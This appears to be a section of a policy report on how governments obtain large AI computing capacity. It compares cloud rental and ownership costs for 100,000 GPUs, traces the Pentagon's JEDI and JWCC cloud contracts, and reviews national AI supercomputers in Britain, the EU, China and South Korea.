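An agency that can't buy a cluster or attract a private partner can rent GPUs from a commercial cloud. At 2026 prices, reserving 100,000 GPUs for four years would cost slightly more than owning them. Paying by the hour would cost more than owning unless the GPUs were idle at least a third of the time. But the agency would first have to find a cloud company with 100,000 GPUs available.

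### What an agency buys when it rents

A metered customer pays by the hour and can stop at any time, but has no claim on GPUs that someone else is using. On these terms, an H100 cost about $2 to $12 an hour in 2026, and one estimate of the market median was $3.39, according to *H100 Rental Price in September 2026*, which Narahari wrote for a company that rents out GPUs.

With reserved capacity, the customer pays for a fixed number of GPUs over a fixed period, whether or not it uses them. Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), charged $5.97 per H100-hour for its prepaid Capacity Blocks in October 2026, according to IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025). Longer commitments are cheaper. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) puts the price of a one-year H100 contract at $2.35 an hour in March 2026.

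For sensitive work, an agency can use a dedicated region, a group of data centres that the cloud company runs only for approved customers. Bloomberg Government's *Amazon to Spend $50 Billion to Expand AI Services to US Agencies* (2025) describes rules on data handling, separation from commercial projects and the nationality of staff. Amazon opened its first government region in 2011, a top-secret one in 2014 and a secret one in 2017. The top-secret region grew out of a CIA contract worth up to $600 million. Agencies share these regions, so an agency cleared to use one may still find too few GPUs free.

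### JEDI and the trouble with a single winner

The Pentagon took more than four years to get a department-wide cloud contract it could use. Its first attempt, the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure (JEDI), would have given one company up to $10 billion over ten years. By April 2018 the Pentagon had answered 1,030 questions about its draft request and wanted more (Bur 2018, *Pentagon updates its JEDI cloud solicitation*).

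| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 2018 | The Pentagon issues the final request for proposals |
| August 2018 | Oracle protests to GAO, which rejects the protest in November |
| December 2018 | Oracle sues in the Court of Federal Claims and loses in July 2019 |
| October 2019 | Microsoft wins the contract |
| November 2019 | Amazon sues |
| February 2020 | A judge halts work on the contract |
| September 2020 | The Pentagon re-examines the bids and chooses Microsoft again |
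| July 2021 | The Pentagon cancels JEDI |
| November 2021 | It invites four companies to bid for a successor |
| December 2022 | All four win contracts |

Oracle objected to awarding the contract to a single company and accused former Amazon employees at the Pentagon of conflicts of interest. Amazon argued that President Trump had pressed the department to choose someone else. *Lawmakers to Trump* (Superville and O'Brien, 2019) reports that in July 2019, while Amazon and Microsoft were the finalists, some members of Congress were urging Trump to delay the award and others were urging him to let it go ahead. The Pentagon's inspector general later found no sign that anyone had pressured the staff who evaluated the bids. But the White House limited what witnesses could say, so the investigators could not establish the full extent of its communications with the department.

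The successor, the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability (JWCC), has a ceiling of $9 billion and an estimated completion date of June 2028, according to Fortune (2022). Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle all received contracts and compete for individual orders, so none of them had much reason to sue. The Department of Defense can also buy directly from the companies instead of through resellers.

JWCC came 52 months after the final JEDI request for proposals. Oak Ridge took only four months longer than that to buy, install and accept Frontier. The delay came from the size of the contract, not from renting itself. But the problem could return with a rented AI cluster, because a large training run works best on GPUs at one site, which usually means one cloud company. An order worth several billion dollars would then go to a single winner, and the losing bidders would have a strong reason to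 challenge the award.

### What the Pentagon has ordered since

The military was slow to start using JWCC. By August 2023 it had placed 13 orders worth just over $200 million (Defense News, 2023). A year later the total was just under $1 billion (DefenseScoop, *Pentagon awards nearly $1B in JWCC task orders*, 2024). In 2025 it reached $2.7 billion, about half of it for unclassified work (MeriTalk, 2025), and Perez reported a total of more than $3.9 billion by the end of fiscal 2025 (also in MeriTalk).

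AFCEA's *Lofty Goals for the Next Version of the Military Cloud* (2026) quotes the programme's manager, Alee Long, as saying that the programme had placed more than 200 orders worth "just over $7 million". Long almost certainly meant billion, since a total in the millions would be far below the earlier figures. All these totals cover the full term of each order, so the Pentagon has paid less so far.

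A JWCC order now takes an average of 45 business days from request to award. If orders total about $7 billion, the average order is worth around $35 million. Renting 100,000 GPUs for four years at $2.50 an hour would cost $8.8 billion, which is about 250 times the average order and nearly the whole JWCC ceiling. The 45-day average is therefore a poor guide to how long such an order would take.

The Pentagon has begun to replace JWCC with a larger contract, JWCC Unified Cloud Marketplace Core. It invited bids on 8 September 2026, after planning to do so between January and March, with offers due on 6 October. The new contract has a ceiling of $21.6 billion over ten years and covers work classified up to top secret, according to *DISA Seeks Offers for $21.6B JWCC UCM Core Cloud IDIQ* (Edwards, 2026). Only US hyperscalers can bid, but customers across the federal government can use the contract.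 MeriTalk reports that separate tiers for smaller cloud companies and new technology should follow in 2027.

The contract's ceiling averages $2.16 billion a year. Renting 100,000 GPUs year-round at $2.50 an hour each would use all of it, leaving nothing for email, logistics software or the military's other cloud services. The Pentagon could raise the ceiling or write a separate contract, but it evidently did not design this one for frontier training.

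### Amazon's plan for government AI

In November 2025 Amazon announced it would invest up to $50 billion in AI and supercomputing for US government customers. It planned to break ground in 2026 and add nearly 1.3 gigawatts across its unclassified, secret and top-secret government regions. That could power around half a million current GPUs, though any single region might not have enough for a frontier training run.

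The announcement does not commit the government to buying anything. It mentions no minimum order, and Amazon can spend less than $50 billion, which is an upper limit. To earn back the full sum over ten years, before running costs and profit, Amazon would need $5 billion a year from these customers. That is more than twice the yearly average of the Pentagon's new ceiling, which several companies will share. Amazon will probably build in stages and watch how much agencies order.

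The expansion has made little visible progress. MeriTalk noted at the time that Amazon had given no locations or detailed schedule. In an update from its Washington conference in June 2026, Amazon mentioned the expansion but did not name a site or report that construction had started. In late October AWS (2026) was still advertising an investment of "up to $50 billion". Amazon may have started work without saying so, since it has good reason to keep the locations of classified data centres secret.

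Amazon has done more to bring agencies onto its existing systems. In June it offered intelligence agencies up to $1 billion in credits, available until October 2030, for moving work to its cloud. The credits reduce the cost of moving, but leaving will be expensive for an agency that has rebuilt its software around Amazon's services. NNSA also announced a cloud environment with AWS that can process secret nuclear-weapons information, the first to be approved for this across the agency. No comparable environment existed when Livermore rejected the cloud for El Capitan in 2018.

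### Donated and temporary capacity

The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) relied partly on donations from companies. The National Science Foundation launched it as a pilot in January 2024, less than three months after a presidential order, to give researchers access to computing, data and models. The pilot included time on government-funded machines, such as Oak Ridge's Summit. Among the donors, Nvidia pledged $30 million over two years, including $24 million of cloud computing, and Microsoft pledged $20 million in cloud credits.

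The NAIRR pilot could start quickly because the machines already existed and companies could donate computing without competitive bidding. It has supported several hundred projects, most of which needed only a small amount of computing. Even at $2.50 per GPU-hour, the cloud computing donated by Nvidia and Microsoft would run 100,000 GPUs for only about a week. In 2023 a federal task force estimated that a full version of NAIRR would cost $2.6 billion over six years, roughly the cost of renting 100,000 GPUs for 14 months at the same price. Donors also decide how much to give and for how long, so an agency could not plan a long training programme around donations.

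DOE's arrangement with Oracle was meant to fill a gap while Argonne waited for its own machines. UChicago News' *Department of Energy announces partnership with Argonne, NVIDIA and Oracle* said in October 2025 that Oracle would "immediately" give DOE access to Nvidia Hopper and Blackwell GPUs. It did not say how many GPUs researchers would get, what DOE would pay or when the access would end. Because Argonne's Equinox machine is late, researchers may depend on Oracle's cloud for much longer than expected.

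### The cost of 100,000 GPUs

A year of continuous use on 100,000 GPUs comes to 876 million GPU-hours. At $2.50 an hour, the rent is $2.19 billion a year.

Suppose that owning the same cluster costs $6 billion up front, including the building, and that the GPUs are worth using for four years. At the Treasury's borrowing rate of 4 percent, the purchase works out to $1.65 billion a year. The cluster draws 150 megawatts, which costs $92 million a year at $70 per megawatt-hour. Staff and maintenance might add $250 million, about 4 percent of the purchase price. The yearly cost of owning is then:

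$1.65 billion + $0.09 billion + $0.25 billion ≈ $2.0 billion, or $2.28 per GPU-hour.

Owning is cheaper than metered rental if the agency uses more than $2.28 ÷ $2.50, or 91 percent, of the available hours.

The $6 billion may be a little high for H100s. GMI Cloud's *2026 Cost of Renting or Buying NVIDIA H100 GPUs for Data Centers* (2026) prices a server with eight of them at $200,000 to $320,000. Spheron's *NVIDIA H100 GPU Price 2026* (2026) gives a similar price per GPU, $25,000 to $35,000 without the server. At the middle of GMI Cloud's range, the 12,500 servers needed for 100,000 GPUs would cost $3.25 billion before the network, storage and building. The first phase of Colossus 1, with 100,000 H100s, cost $5.3 billion with all three included. At that price, owning costs $2.06 per GPU-hour.

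The table shows how much of the time an agency would have to use its own GPUs before owning them became cheaper than renting only the hours it needed.

| Rental price per H100-hour | Rent for a full year | Break-even if the cluster costs $6 billion | Break-even if it costs $5.3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.70 (one-year contract, October 2025) | $1.5 billion | Never | Never |
| $2.35 (one-year contract, March 2026) | $2.1 billion | 97% | 88% |
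| $2.50 (assumed) | $2.2 billion | 91% | 82% |
| $3.39 (median metered price) | $3.0 billion | 67% | 61% |
| $5.97 (AWS Capacity Blocks) | $5.2 billion | 38% | 34% |

A federal cluster as busy as Frontier, at 87 percent utilization, would cost much less than renting at the median metered price. One-year contracts charge for idle hours, as owning does, so the saving from owning would not depend on how busy the GPUs were. At $2.35 an hour, owning would save between 3 and 12 percent. A modest increase in maintenance costs could make owning more expensive, so this difference is too small to settle the matter.

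How long the agency keeps the cluster matters more. Using the $6 billion cluster for five years instead of four would lower the cost of owning to $1.93 per GPU-hour and break-even against $2.50 to 77 percent. Replacing it after three years would raise the cost to $2.86.

An agency that needed the cluster for only one 90-day training run a year would do better to rent. The run would cost about $730 million at the median price, or $1.3 billion at the Capacity Blocks price, compared with about $2 billion for a year of ownership. But these prices are for customers who want far fewer GPUs. Someone asking for 100,000 might get a discount or have to pay extra to displace other customers. A classified region would probably cost more.

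Older government studies favoured owning more strongly. DOE's Magellan project, which tested clouds for scientific work at Argonne and Berkeley, concluded in 2011 that the department's own centres typically cost between a third and a seventh as much as commercial clouds. In 2018 NASA's supercomputing staff found that the full hourly cost of their machines was lower than Amazon's cheapest price for computing alone. These studies are good evidence that a busy scientific centre can be cheap to run. However, they came from organisations that run their own computers and predate the specialised GPU clouds whose competition has pushed rental prices down, so they are weak evidence about the price of an AI cluster today.

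### Speed, newer chips and yearly budgets

Renting is faster if the GPUs are already running. A customer with a JWCC contract could get a small cluster in a few months. According to GMI Cloud, which sells rental capacity, buyers wait 6 to 12 months for H100 servers, and an agency without a suitable hall would need more than a year to build one. The agency would also need operators for its own cluster, and it would need people who can train a model whether it rented or bought.

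An agency that rents on a one-year contract can move to newer chips when the contract ends, while an owner has to find someone to take the old ones. However, the agency risks having to renew at a higher price. The rate for a one-year H100 contract rose by almost 40 percent between October 2025 and March 2026, which would have added about $570 million to the yearly rent for 100,000 GPUs. A four-year reservation would protect the agency from such increases but tie it to ageing hardware, much as ownership would.

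Metered rental is the easiest arrangement to fit into a yearly budget, because an agency can pay each month's bill from that year's appropriation. This advantage shrinks as the commitment grows, since a long reservation of a dedicated cluster might count as a capital lease. Even one year's rent of $2.2 billion is about twice DOE's budget for its whole science computing programme.

A late budget can also do more harm to an agency that rents computing capacity than to one that owns its machines. If Congress cut the funding for a machine that DOE owned, the department could shut it down and restart it later. If DOE stopped paying for rented GPUs, the cloud company could give them to another customer within days, and DOE might not get them back.

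### Security

The large cloud companies already handle secret and top-secret data, and they can spend more on security than most agencies. According to AFCEA, most JWCC work runs at the Pentagon's two highest impact levels for cloud security, which cover sensitive unclassified and secret data.

Renting still means trusting the cloud provider's staff and suppliers. ProPublica reported in July 2025 that Microsoft had used engineers in China to help maintain Pentagon cloud systems, supervised by American "escorts" who often lacked the skill to check their work. Microsoft ended the practice within days. A national laboratory also relies on vendors' engineers, but it decides who enters the building and can itself disconnect the machine from outside networks.

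Security rules would also limit the computing capacity available for a secret training run. If an agency's classified cloud region were full, it could not move the work to a cheaper commercial data centre.

### Whether a cloud would rent out 100,000 GPUs

In early 2026, SemiAnalysis found that on-demand rental capacity was sold out for every type of GPU, and that customers were keeping what they had even after prices rose. An agency could not have rented 100,000 GPUs on demand at the time.

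The largest cloud companies may not want to rent computing capacity to governments for AI training. Lockwood quotes Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, as saying in 2024 that renting out raw GPUs for other people's training was "a business we turn away", because Microsoft had so much demand for running finished models. Lockwood warns DOE not to treat such companies as ordinary vendors. They build data centres mainly to develop and sell their own AI products, so DOE's money matters less to them than to a supercomputer maker.

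Companies do let others use large blocks of capacity when the terms suit them, as SpaceX did when it let Anthropic use all of Colossus 1. AWS says it now gains 750 megawatts of usable capacity a year at sites it already owns by changing how it routes power and places customers' work, according to EconoTimes' *AWS Reworks Expansion to Add Data Center Capacity in About One Year*. That is five times what the example cluster needs, so a company of Amazon's size could accommodate a government customer if it chose to put that customer ahead of others.

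AWS also says it can now add a data-centre room in about a year, down from about 30 months. It would probably want a firm commitment before filling such a room with GPUs for one agency, since it would have few other customers for them in a classified region. The agency would then wait about a year and pay for every hour, used or not, without owning the machines at the end.

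## Government AI supercomputers outside the United States

Britain, Germany and South Korea have each bought a national AI supercomputer that came into use 19 to 23 months after the contract, less than half as long as Frontier took. All three ordered Nvidia chips that were already in production. China's LineShine, which uses a purpose-built processor, took about three years. Together, the four machines have about 3 percent of the computing power of Colossus 2, the largest private site.

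### Isambard-AI in Bristol

In spring 2023 a review for the British government, *The Future of Compute*, found that the country had almost no large machines for AI research. The government set up a £900 million computing fund, and in early July it asked supercomputer centres which of them could house a big AI machine within 12 months. The University of Bristol had a head start because it was already buying a smaller machine, Isambard 3, and had found a car park on a science park with up to 5 megawatts of power (McIntosh-Smith, Alam and Woods, *Isambard-AI*, 2024).

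The University of Bristol proposed a machine with 3,000 GPUs in mid-July. Officials asked for one as large as the power supply allowed, and announced the award on 13 September. The university then ran a quick procurement and gave the contract to HPE in mid-October. HPE and Nvidia fitted 5,448 GH200 chips, each combining an H100 GPU with a CPU, within the 5-megawatt power supply. Britain went from its first inquiry to a signed contract in three and a half months, whereas choosing a vendor for Frontier and negotiating took 13 months.

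The machine sits in modular data halls, which are built in sections at a factory and trucked to the site. The first hall, for 168 of the GPUs, arrived on 11 March 2024. Workers assembled it in 24 hours, and the computer was running its factory tests again by 26 March. Planning permission took eight weeks, compared with at least six months in the city centre.

The full machine took much longer. Bristol had planned to have it working within 12 months of the contract, but the University of Bristol's *Inside the UK's most powerful AI supercomputer* puts the main site construction in mid-2024, the installation in early 2025 and the first real users in August 2025, 22 months after the contract. HPE built the cabinets in Czechia, and moving them into the hall took 48 hours, according to IT Pro's *Inside Isambard-AI*. Installing them therefore accounts for very little of the 22 months.

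Isambard-AI cost £225 million to build, and the British government is paying another £75 million to run it for five years (TechFinitive's *UK unveils its AI supercomputer*). The construction cost works out to about $55,000 per GPU, including the data halls. The first phase of Colossus 1 cost about $53,000 per GPU on the same basis, so Britain paid little extra for building on a small scale.

Researchers and companies apply for time through a national programme, and start-ups backed by the government's £500 million Sovereign AI fund get dedicated access. Projects include British language models that cover Welsh, Gaelic and Cornish, research on the security of AI agents, and protein modelling for heart disease. In June 2025, the University of Bristol's *Lifting the lid on Isambard-AI, the UK’s fastest AI supercomputer* reported that almost 60 projects had used around 100,000 GPU-hours on the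 early system since January, roughly 15 percent of what its 168 GPUs could have supplied.

### Edinburgh's cancelled and revived machine

In October 2023 the government also chose the University of Edinburgh to host Britain's first exascale computer, an £800 million machine due in 2025. The university spent £31 million on a new wing to house it. On 2 August 2024, the government elected a month earlier withdrew the money, citing budget constraints (Data Center Dynamics' *University of Edinburgh's vice chancellor lobbies politicians to restore exascale supercomputer funding*). Isambard-AI went ahead, probably because Bristol had signed its contract and HPE was already delivering the hardware.

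The British government revived the project ten months later. *University set to host £750m National Supercomputer* (2025), from EPCC, the university's supercomputing centre, gives the new funding as up to £750 million. The money came from a spending review, which sets government budgets for several years at once.

Construction at the site began in June 2026 and should finish in autumn 2027, according to EPCC's *UK’s £750m supercomputer milestone as turf cut in Edinburgh* (2026). UK Research and Innovation, the national research funding agency, will own the machine. Even if the hardware is ready when construction finishes, the project will be about two years late. The cancellation lasted ten months, so restarting the project has added at least as much delay.

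### How EuroHPC shares the cost

The European Union buys its largest public supercomputers through the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, a body that pools money from the Union and participating countries. For the biggest machines, EuroHPC pays up to half the purchase price, and the host country and its partners pay the rest. Each side gets computing time in proportion to its contribution. The arrangement lets smaller countries buy part of a machine they could not afford alone, but several governments have to agree before anyone can order it.

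JUPITER, at Germany's Jülich Supercomputing Centre, is the first exascale machine bought this way. EuroHPC chose Jülich as the host in June 2022 and signed a contract in October 2023 with the German company ParTec and the French company Eviden, whose supercomputer business is now called Bull. Germany's chancellor opened the machine in September 2025, 23 months later. It has 5,884 nodes with four GH200 chips each, about 23,500 chips in total. It also uses modular halls. Researchers use it for climate simulations and for training European language models.

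JUPITER's budget was €500 million, including about six years of operation. EuroHPC paid half, and the German federal government and the state of North Rhine-Westphalia paid a quarter each. Even with running costs, that is about €21,000 per GPU, less than half of what Isambard-AI cost per GPU to build. Nvidia probably gave JUPITER's suppliers a large discount.

On 31 August 2026 EuroHPC announced a €387.8 million contract with Bull for the LUMI-AI supercomputer in Kajaani, Finland. It is the sixth contract under EuroHPC's programme of "AI factories", which combine supercomputers with help for start-ups and smaller companies (Kelly 2026, *EuroHPC selects Bull to lead €387m Lumi-AI supercomputer contract*). It is Bull's first major deal since the French government took the company back into state ownership.

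EuroHPC will pay half the price of the LUMI AI Factory's supercomputer and receive half of its computing time. Finland, Czechia, Denmark, Estonia, Norway and Poland will share the other half. The price covers the hardware, delivery, installation and some years of maintenance, according to Rißka's *LUMI AI Factory*. The whole programme, including a quantum computer and a service centre, will cost €650 million, of which Finland is paying €250 million.

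LUMI-AI is due to start running in 2027. The partners have not published final performance figures, but they expect about twice the conventional speed of the existing LUMI machine, which scores about 380 petaflops on the TOP500 test, and about ten times its speed at running AI models. LUMI-AI will therefore fall short of an exaflop at 64-bit precision. It will use AMD's MI430X, the same GPU as Oak Ridge's Discovery. DOE announced Discovery ten months before EuroHPC signed the contract for LUMI-AI, yet Discovery is due a year after LUMI-AI. The comparison is rough because Discovery will be much larger, but it supports Lockwood's suggestion that a laboratory can delay choosing a supplier without delaying delivery.

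EuroHPC's slowest step has been reaching a contract. JUPITER's contract came 16 months after its host was chosen, and LUMI-AI's came 16 months after its consortium launched in April 2025. Frontier's took only 13 months, even though its GPU was still unfinished.

### The planned gigafactories

In February 2025 the European Commission proposed building four "AI gigafactories". Each would have about 100,000 advanced AI chips, more than four times as many as the JUPITER supercomputer. Private investors would share the cost with the Union and its member states. By June 2025 the Commission had received 76 non-binding expressions of interest.

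The Commission has since enlarged the plan, but in November 2026, 21 months after the proposal, the gigafactories had not got past planning. One gigafactory would be about the size of Argonne's proposed Solstice machine, and both need private money because public computing budgets are too small to cover them.

### LineShine in Shenzhen

The National Supercomputing Center in Shenzhen built LineShine with its own cloud-computing arm and other partners. Construction of the site began in November 2022. Hardware development began in 2023 and included at least part of the work on a new processor. Staff first switched the machine on in December 2025. It took first place on the TOP500 list in June 2026 and was still first in November, Xinhua reports.

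LineShine's cost is not public. China's science ministry founded the centre in 2009, so the state probably paid for most of the machine, but no published account gives the source of the money. *Report On The Chinese LineShine System* (Dongarra, 2026) describes the hardware but gives no price. LineShine has 22,680 nodes, each with two LX2 processors. The designers gave each of the processor's 304 cores a unit for matrix arithmetic, the main operation in AI training, instead of adding separate GPUs.

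US export controls were a major reason for the choice of a Chinese processor. The United States put the Shenzhen centre on a trade blacklist in April 2021, so suppliers needed a licence to sell it American technology. In October 2022 it restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China more generally, and LineShine's hardware development started the following year. Peddie's *China builds exascale supercomputer without GPUs* calls the machine a direct response to the controls.

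The controls are a weaker explanation for the absence of GPUs. *Breaking the Training Barrier of Billion-Parameter Universal Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (2026) describes another Chinese exascale machine with eight GPU-like accelerators in each of its 5,632 nodes, about 45,000 in total. So China could also build an accelerated machine, although it may not have had enough accelerators for both. Japan's Fugaku, built without such restrictions, also uses only CPUs.

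LineShine's designers had technical reasons as well. Sun Yat-sen University's *SYSU-Led Supercomputer LineShine Tops 2026 TOP500 Global Ranking* says the design removes the delay in moving data between CPUs and GPUs. Morgan (2026) argues in *AMD And Nvidia Are Neck And Neck In HPC Supercomputing* that a CPU-only machine is relatively simple to build, and that its size is limited mainly by space and power, which China has. Morgan believes Huawei helped design the processor, while Dongarra says its manufacturer has not been stated.

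### Whether LineShine suits AI training

LineShine can train AI models, but it is a poor choice for frontier models. Its theoretical peak at 16-bit precision is about 11 exaflops, less than the Frontier supercomputer's 14.4 and about the same as that of 11,000 H100s. JUPITER's 64-bit score is less than half of LineShine's, but its 16-bit peak is about twice as high, and it uses less than half as much power.

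LineShine is also short of fast memory. Each node has 64 gigabytes, while a single GH200 in Isambard-AI has 96. A node has another 512 gigabytes of slower memory, so large models will fit, but the software has to keep moving data between the two. The processor also doesn't support the 8-bit floating-point numbers that AI developers increasingly use for training, though it does handle 8-bit integers.

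Despite its unusual processor, LineShine runs PyTorch, the most widely used training software. Researchers have used 20,480 of its nodes, about 90 percent of the machine, to train models with billions of parameters that predict the forces between atoms. Dongarra also reports an AI weather model and a search through 10 trillion possible drug compounds. These are all scientific applications, and Dongarra's list does not include training a large language model.

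LineShine is therefore better evidence that China can build a scientific supercomputer without American chips than that it has a state programme to train frontier AI. It may also be a poor guide to how much computing the Chinese government has. Morgan lists two other exascale machines, in Qingdao and Guangzhou, that China has not entered in the ranking, and suspects there are more.

### South Korea's failed tenders

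The Korea Institute of Science and Technology Information (KISTI), which runs South Korea's national supercomputers, tried to buy its sixth in 2023, but all four tenders failed. ChatGPT's success had set off a rush for GPUs that raised their prices well beyond what the 292.9 billion won budget assumed. Asia Economy's *448.3 Billion Won National Supercomputer No.6, Competition Among NVIDIA, AMD, and Intel* reports that the government spent about a year getting the budget raised by 53 percent, to 448.3 billion won.

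KISTI's next attempt, in February 2025, failed because HPE was the only bidder. A second round closed 12 days later with offers from HPE and Lenovo, according to Asia Economy. The requirement for competition therefore caused a much shorter delay than the fixed budget, which had delayed KISTI by more than a year.

In May 2025 KISTI signed a contract with HPE for Hangang, a supercomputer named after the Han River. The contract is worth 382.5 billion won, about $270 million, including 78 billion won for five years of maintenance. KISTI (2025) expected to finish the machine in the first half of 2026. 박 (2026) reports in *국내 최대 슈퍼컴퓨터 6호기 가동…고성능 GPU 8496개 장착* that KISTI held the launch ceremony on 2 November 2026 and that full service is due to start on 16 December. Selected researchers are already using the machine in a trial.

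Hangang has 8,496 GPUs and a 64-bit peak of 614 petaflops. It entered the November 2026 TOP500 in 12th place with a score of 342.6 petaflops (Edaily's *국가 슈퍼컴 6호기 '한강' 세계 순위 12위 기록* (2026)). KISTI intends it for simulation and AI, including AI projects that use 50 to 200 GPUs for up to three months. Such long runs would be hard to fit into Frontier's queue. But 200 GPUs running for three months at 30 percent efficiency would do only about a fortieth of the computing needed to train GPT-4.

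Korea's Hangang and Britain's Isambard-AI are useful to compare because they have the same supplier and the same main chip, Nvidia's GH200. Hangang took 19 months after its contract was signed, and Isambard-AI took 22. But Britain signed within four months of first asking for hosts, while Korea signed about two years after its first failed tenders. As a result, Korean researchers are getting the GH200 more than a year after British ones, and about three years after Nvidia started making it in volume.

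### South Korea's bulk purchase of GPUs

While KISTI was signing its contract, the South Korean government was also arranging for cloud companies to buy and run GPUs. A supplementary budget in May 2025 provided 1.46 trillion won, about $1.1 billion, for 13,000 GPUs. After a month of bidding, assessments and site visits, the government chose Naver Cloud, NHN Cloud and Kakao. It announced the choice on 28 July, according to Asia Economy's *Naver, Kakao, and NHN to Secure GPUs with 1.5 Trillion Won Budget*.

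The first GPUs arrived around the start of December, seven months after the budget (Asia Economy's *Initial Batch of Nvidia GPUs Arrives in Korea*). On 22 December the science ministry invited universities, institutes and companies to apply for 4,336 of them by late January 2026. The project was much faster than Hangang because the companies already had data centres and were used to ordering from Nvidia.

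The companies keep some of the GPUs for their own business, probably in return for housing and running the rest. The government planned to use about 10,000 of the 13,000 GPUs, so it paid roughly $110,000 for each one it could offer to researchers and other users. This reverses the arrangement at Lux, where a private company is supposed to help pay for a machine that government staff run.

A second round in 2026 is worth about 2.08 trillion won. The government allocated 4,120 newer Nvidia GPUs to Naver Cloud, which will keep 1,576, or 38 percent, according to Asia Economy's *Naver Cloud Secures Rights to Use 1,576 GPUs in Government Project*. Naver kept about 25 percent in the first round. The government wants 50,000 GPUs by 2030 (Asia Economy's *Baek Kyunghoon*).

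The GPUs are spread across several companies' data centres, which is the main problem for frontier training. They can support hundreds of separate projects, but no team could train one model efficiently on all 13,000 without much faster links between the sites.

### Speed and size compared

Like the earlier estimates for Frontier, those in the table are based on 90 days of exclusive use at 30 percent of the 16-bit peak. A dash marks a figure that is not public or does not apply.

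| Programme | Contract | Open to users | Cost | Main chips | 16-bit peak (exaflops) | Operations in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isambard-AI | October 2023 | August 2025 | £225 million | 5,448 GPUs | 5.4 | 1.3 × 10²⁵ |
| Edinburgh | – | Building due autumn 2027 | Up to £750 million | – | – | – |
| JUPITER | October 2023 | September 2025 | €500 million with running costs | About 23,500 GPUs | 23 | 5.4 × 10²⁵ |
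| LUMI-AI | August 2026 | Due 2027 | €387.8 million | – | – | – |
| LineShine | – | By June 2026 | – | 45,360 CPUs | 11 | 2.6 × 10²⁵ |
| Hangang | May 2025 | December 2026 | 382.5 billion won | 8,496 GPUs | 8.4 | 2.0 × 10²⁵ |
| Korean bulk purchase | July 2025 | Early 2026 | 1.46 trillion won | About 13,000 GPUs | – | – |

In 90 days, JUPITER, LineShine and Hangang could each do roughly the computing needed to train GPT-4, or more. Isambard-AI would need about five months. These are best cases, since all four machines serve many users. Even JUPITER, the strongest of them for AI, would need more than two years to train Grok 4.

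### Which methods would work at a larger size

Buying chips already in production was the biggest reason these systems were ready quickly. Isambard-AI, JUPITER and Hangang all used the GH200, and all took about the same time from contract to use, although three different institutions bought them. The same approach should work for a system ten times the size of Isambard-AI, which would need about 54,000 GPUs, roughly half the number xAI installed in the first phase of Colossus 1. A system a hundred times the size would need about 545,000, close to the estimated number at Colossus 2, and a new buyer could not expect to get that many quickly while Nvidia and AMD are sold out. Buying chips already in production also exposes a government to the market price, as KISTI found in 2023.

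Modular halls clearly helped with Isambard-AI's first 168 GPUs. The evidence that they helped with the full machine is weaker, because it was about ten months late and took slightly longer than Hangang. Still, a builder can repeat a standard module many times, much as Amazon did with its buildings at New Carlisle.

Power supply is harder to scale up than modular halls. Bristol could build Isambard-AI quickly because its car park already had 5 megawatts available, and officials sized the machine to fit. Ten such machines would need 50 megawatts, a little more than Oak Ridge prepared for Frontier, and a hundred would need about 500, which few sites have to spare. A government could install modular halls in weeks and then wait years for a grid connection, unless it used on-site turbines as xAI did.

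Britain saved time by choosing a host after a quick inquiry instead of a long competition, though Bristol still ran a procurement for the hardware. HPE was already supplying Isambard 3, so it knew the site and had an advantage over other bidders. Few companies would sue over a £225 million university machine, but they might over a contract ten times as large, and almost certainly would over one a hundred times as large. The Pentagon's $10 billion JEDI contract led to such lawsuits.

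Multi-year funding seems to make a project less likely to be cancelled, but not faster. EuroHPC draws on the European Union's seven-year budget but still took 16 months to reach each contract. South Korea's bulk purchase, the quickest of all these projects, used a one-off supplementary budget. The Edinburgh project lost its funding because a new government could still withdraw it. A signed contract would probably have protected it better than a promise, because cancelling would then have cost money too.

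Funding would also be the first thing to run short at a larger scale. Ten Isambard-AIs would cost about £2.25 billion, three times the budget for the Edinburgh machine that Britain cancelled and then revived. A hundred would cost £22.5 billion, at a price per GPU that already matches what private builders pay. The government could try to negotiate a discount like JUPITER's, but Nvidia has less reason to offer one now that it can sell every chip it makes.
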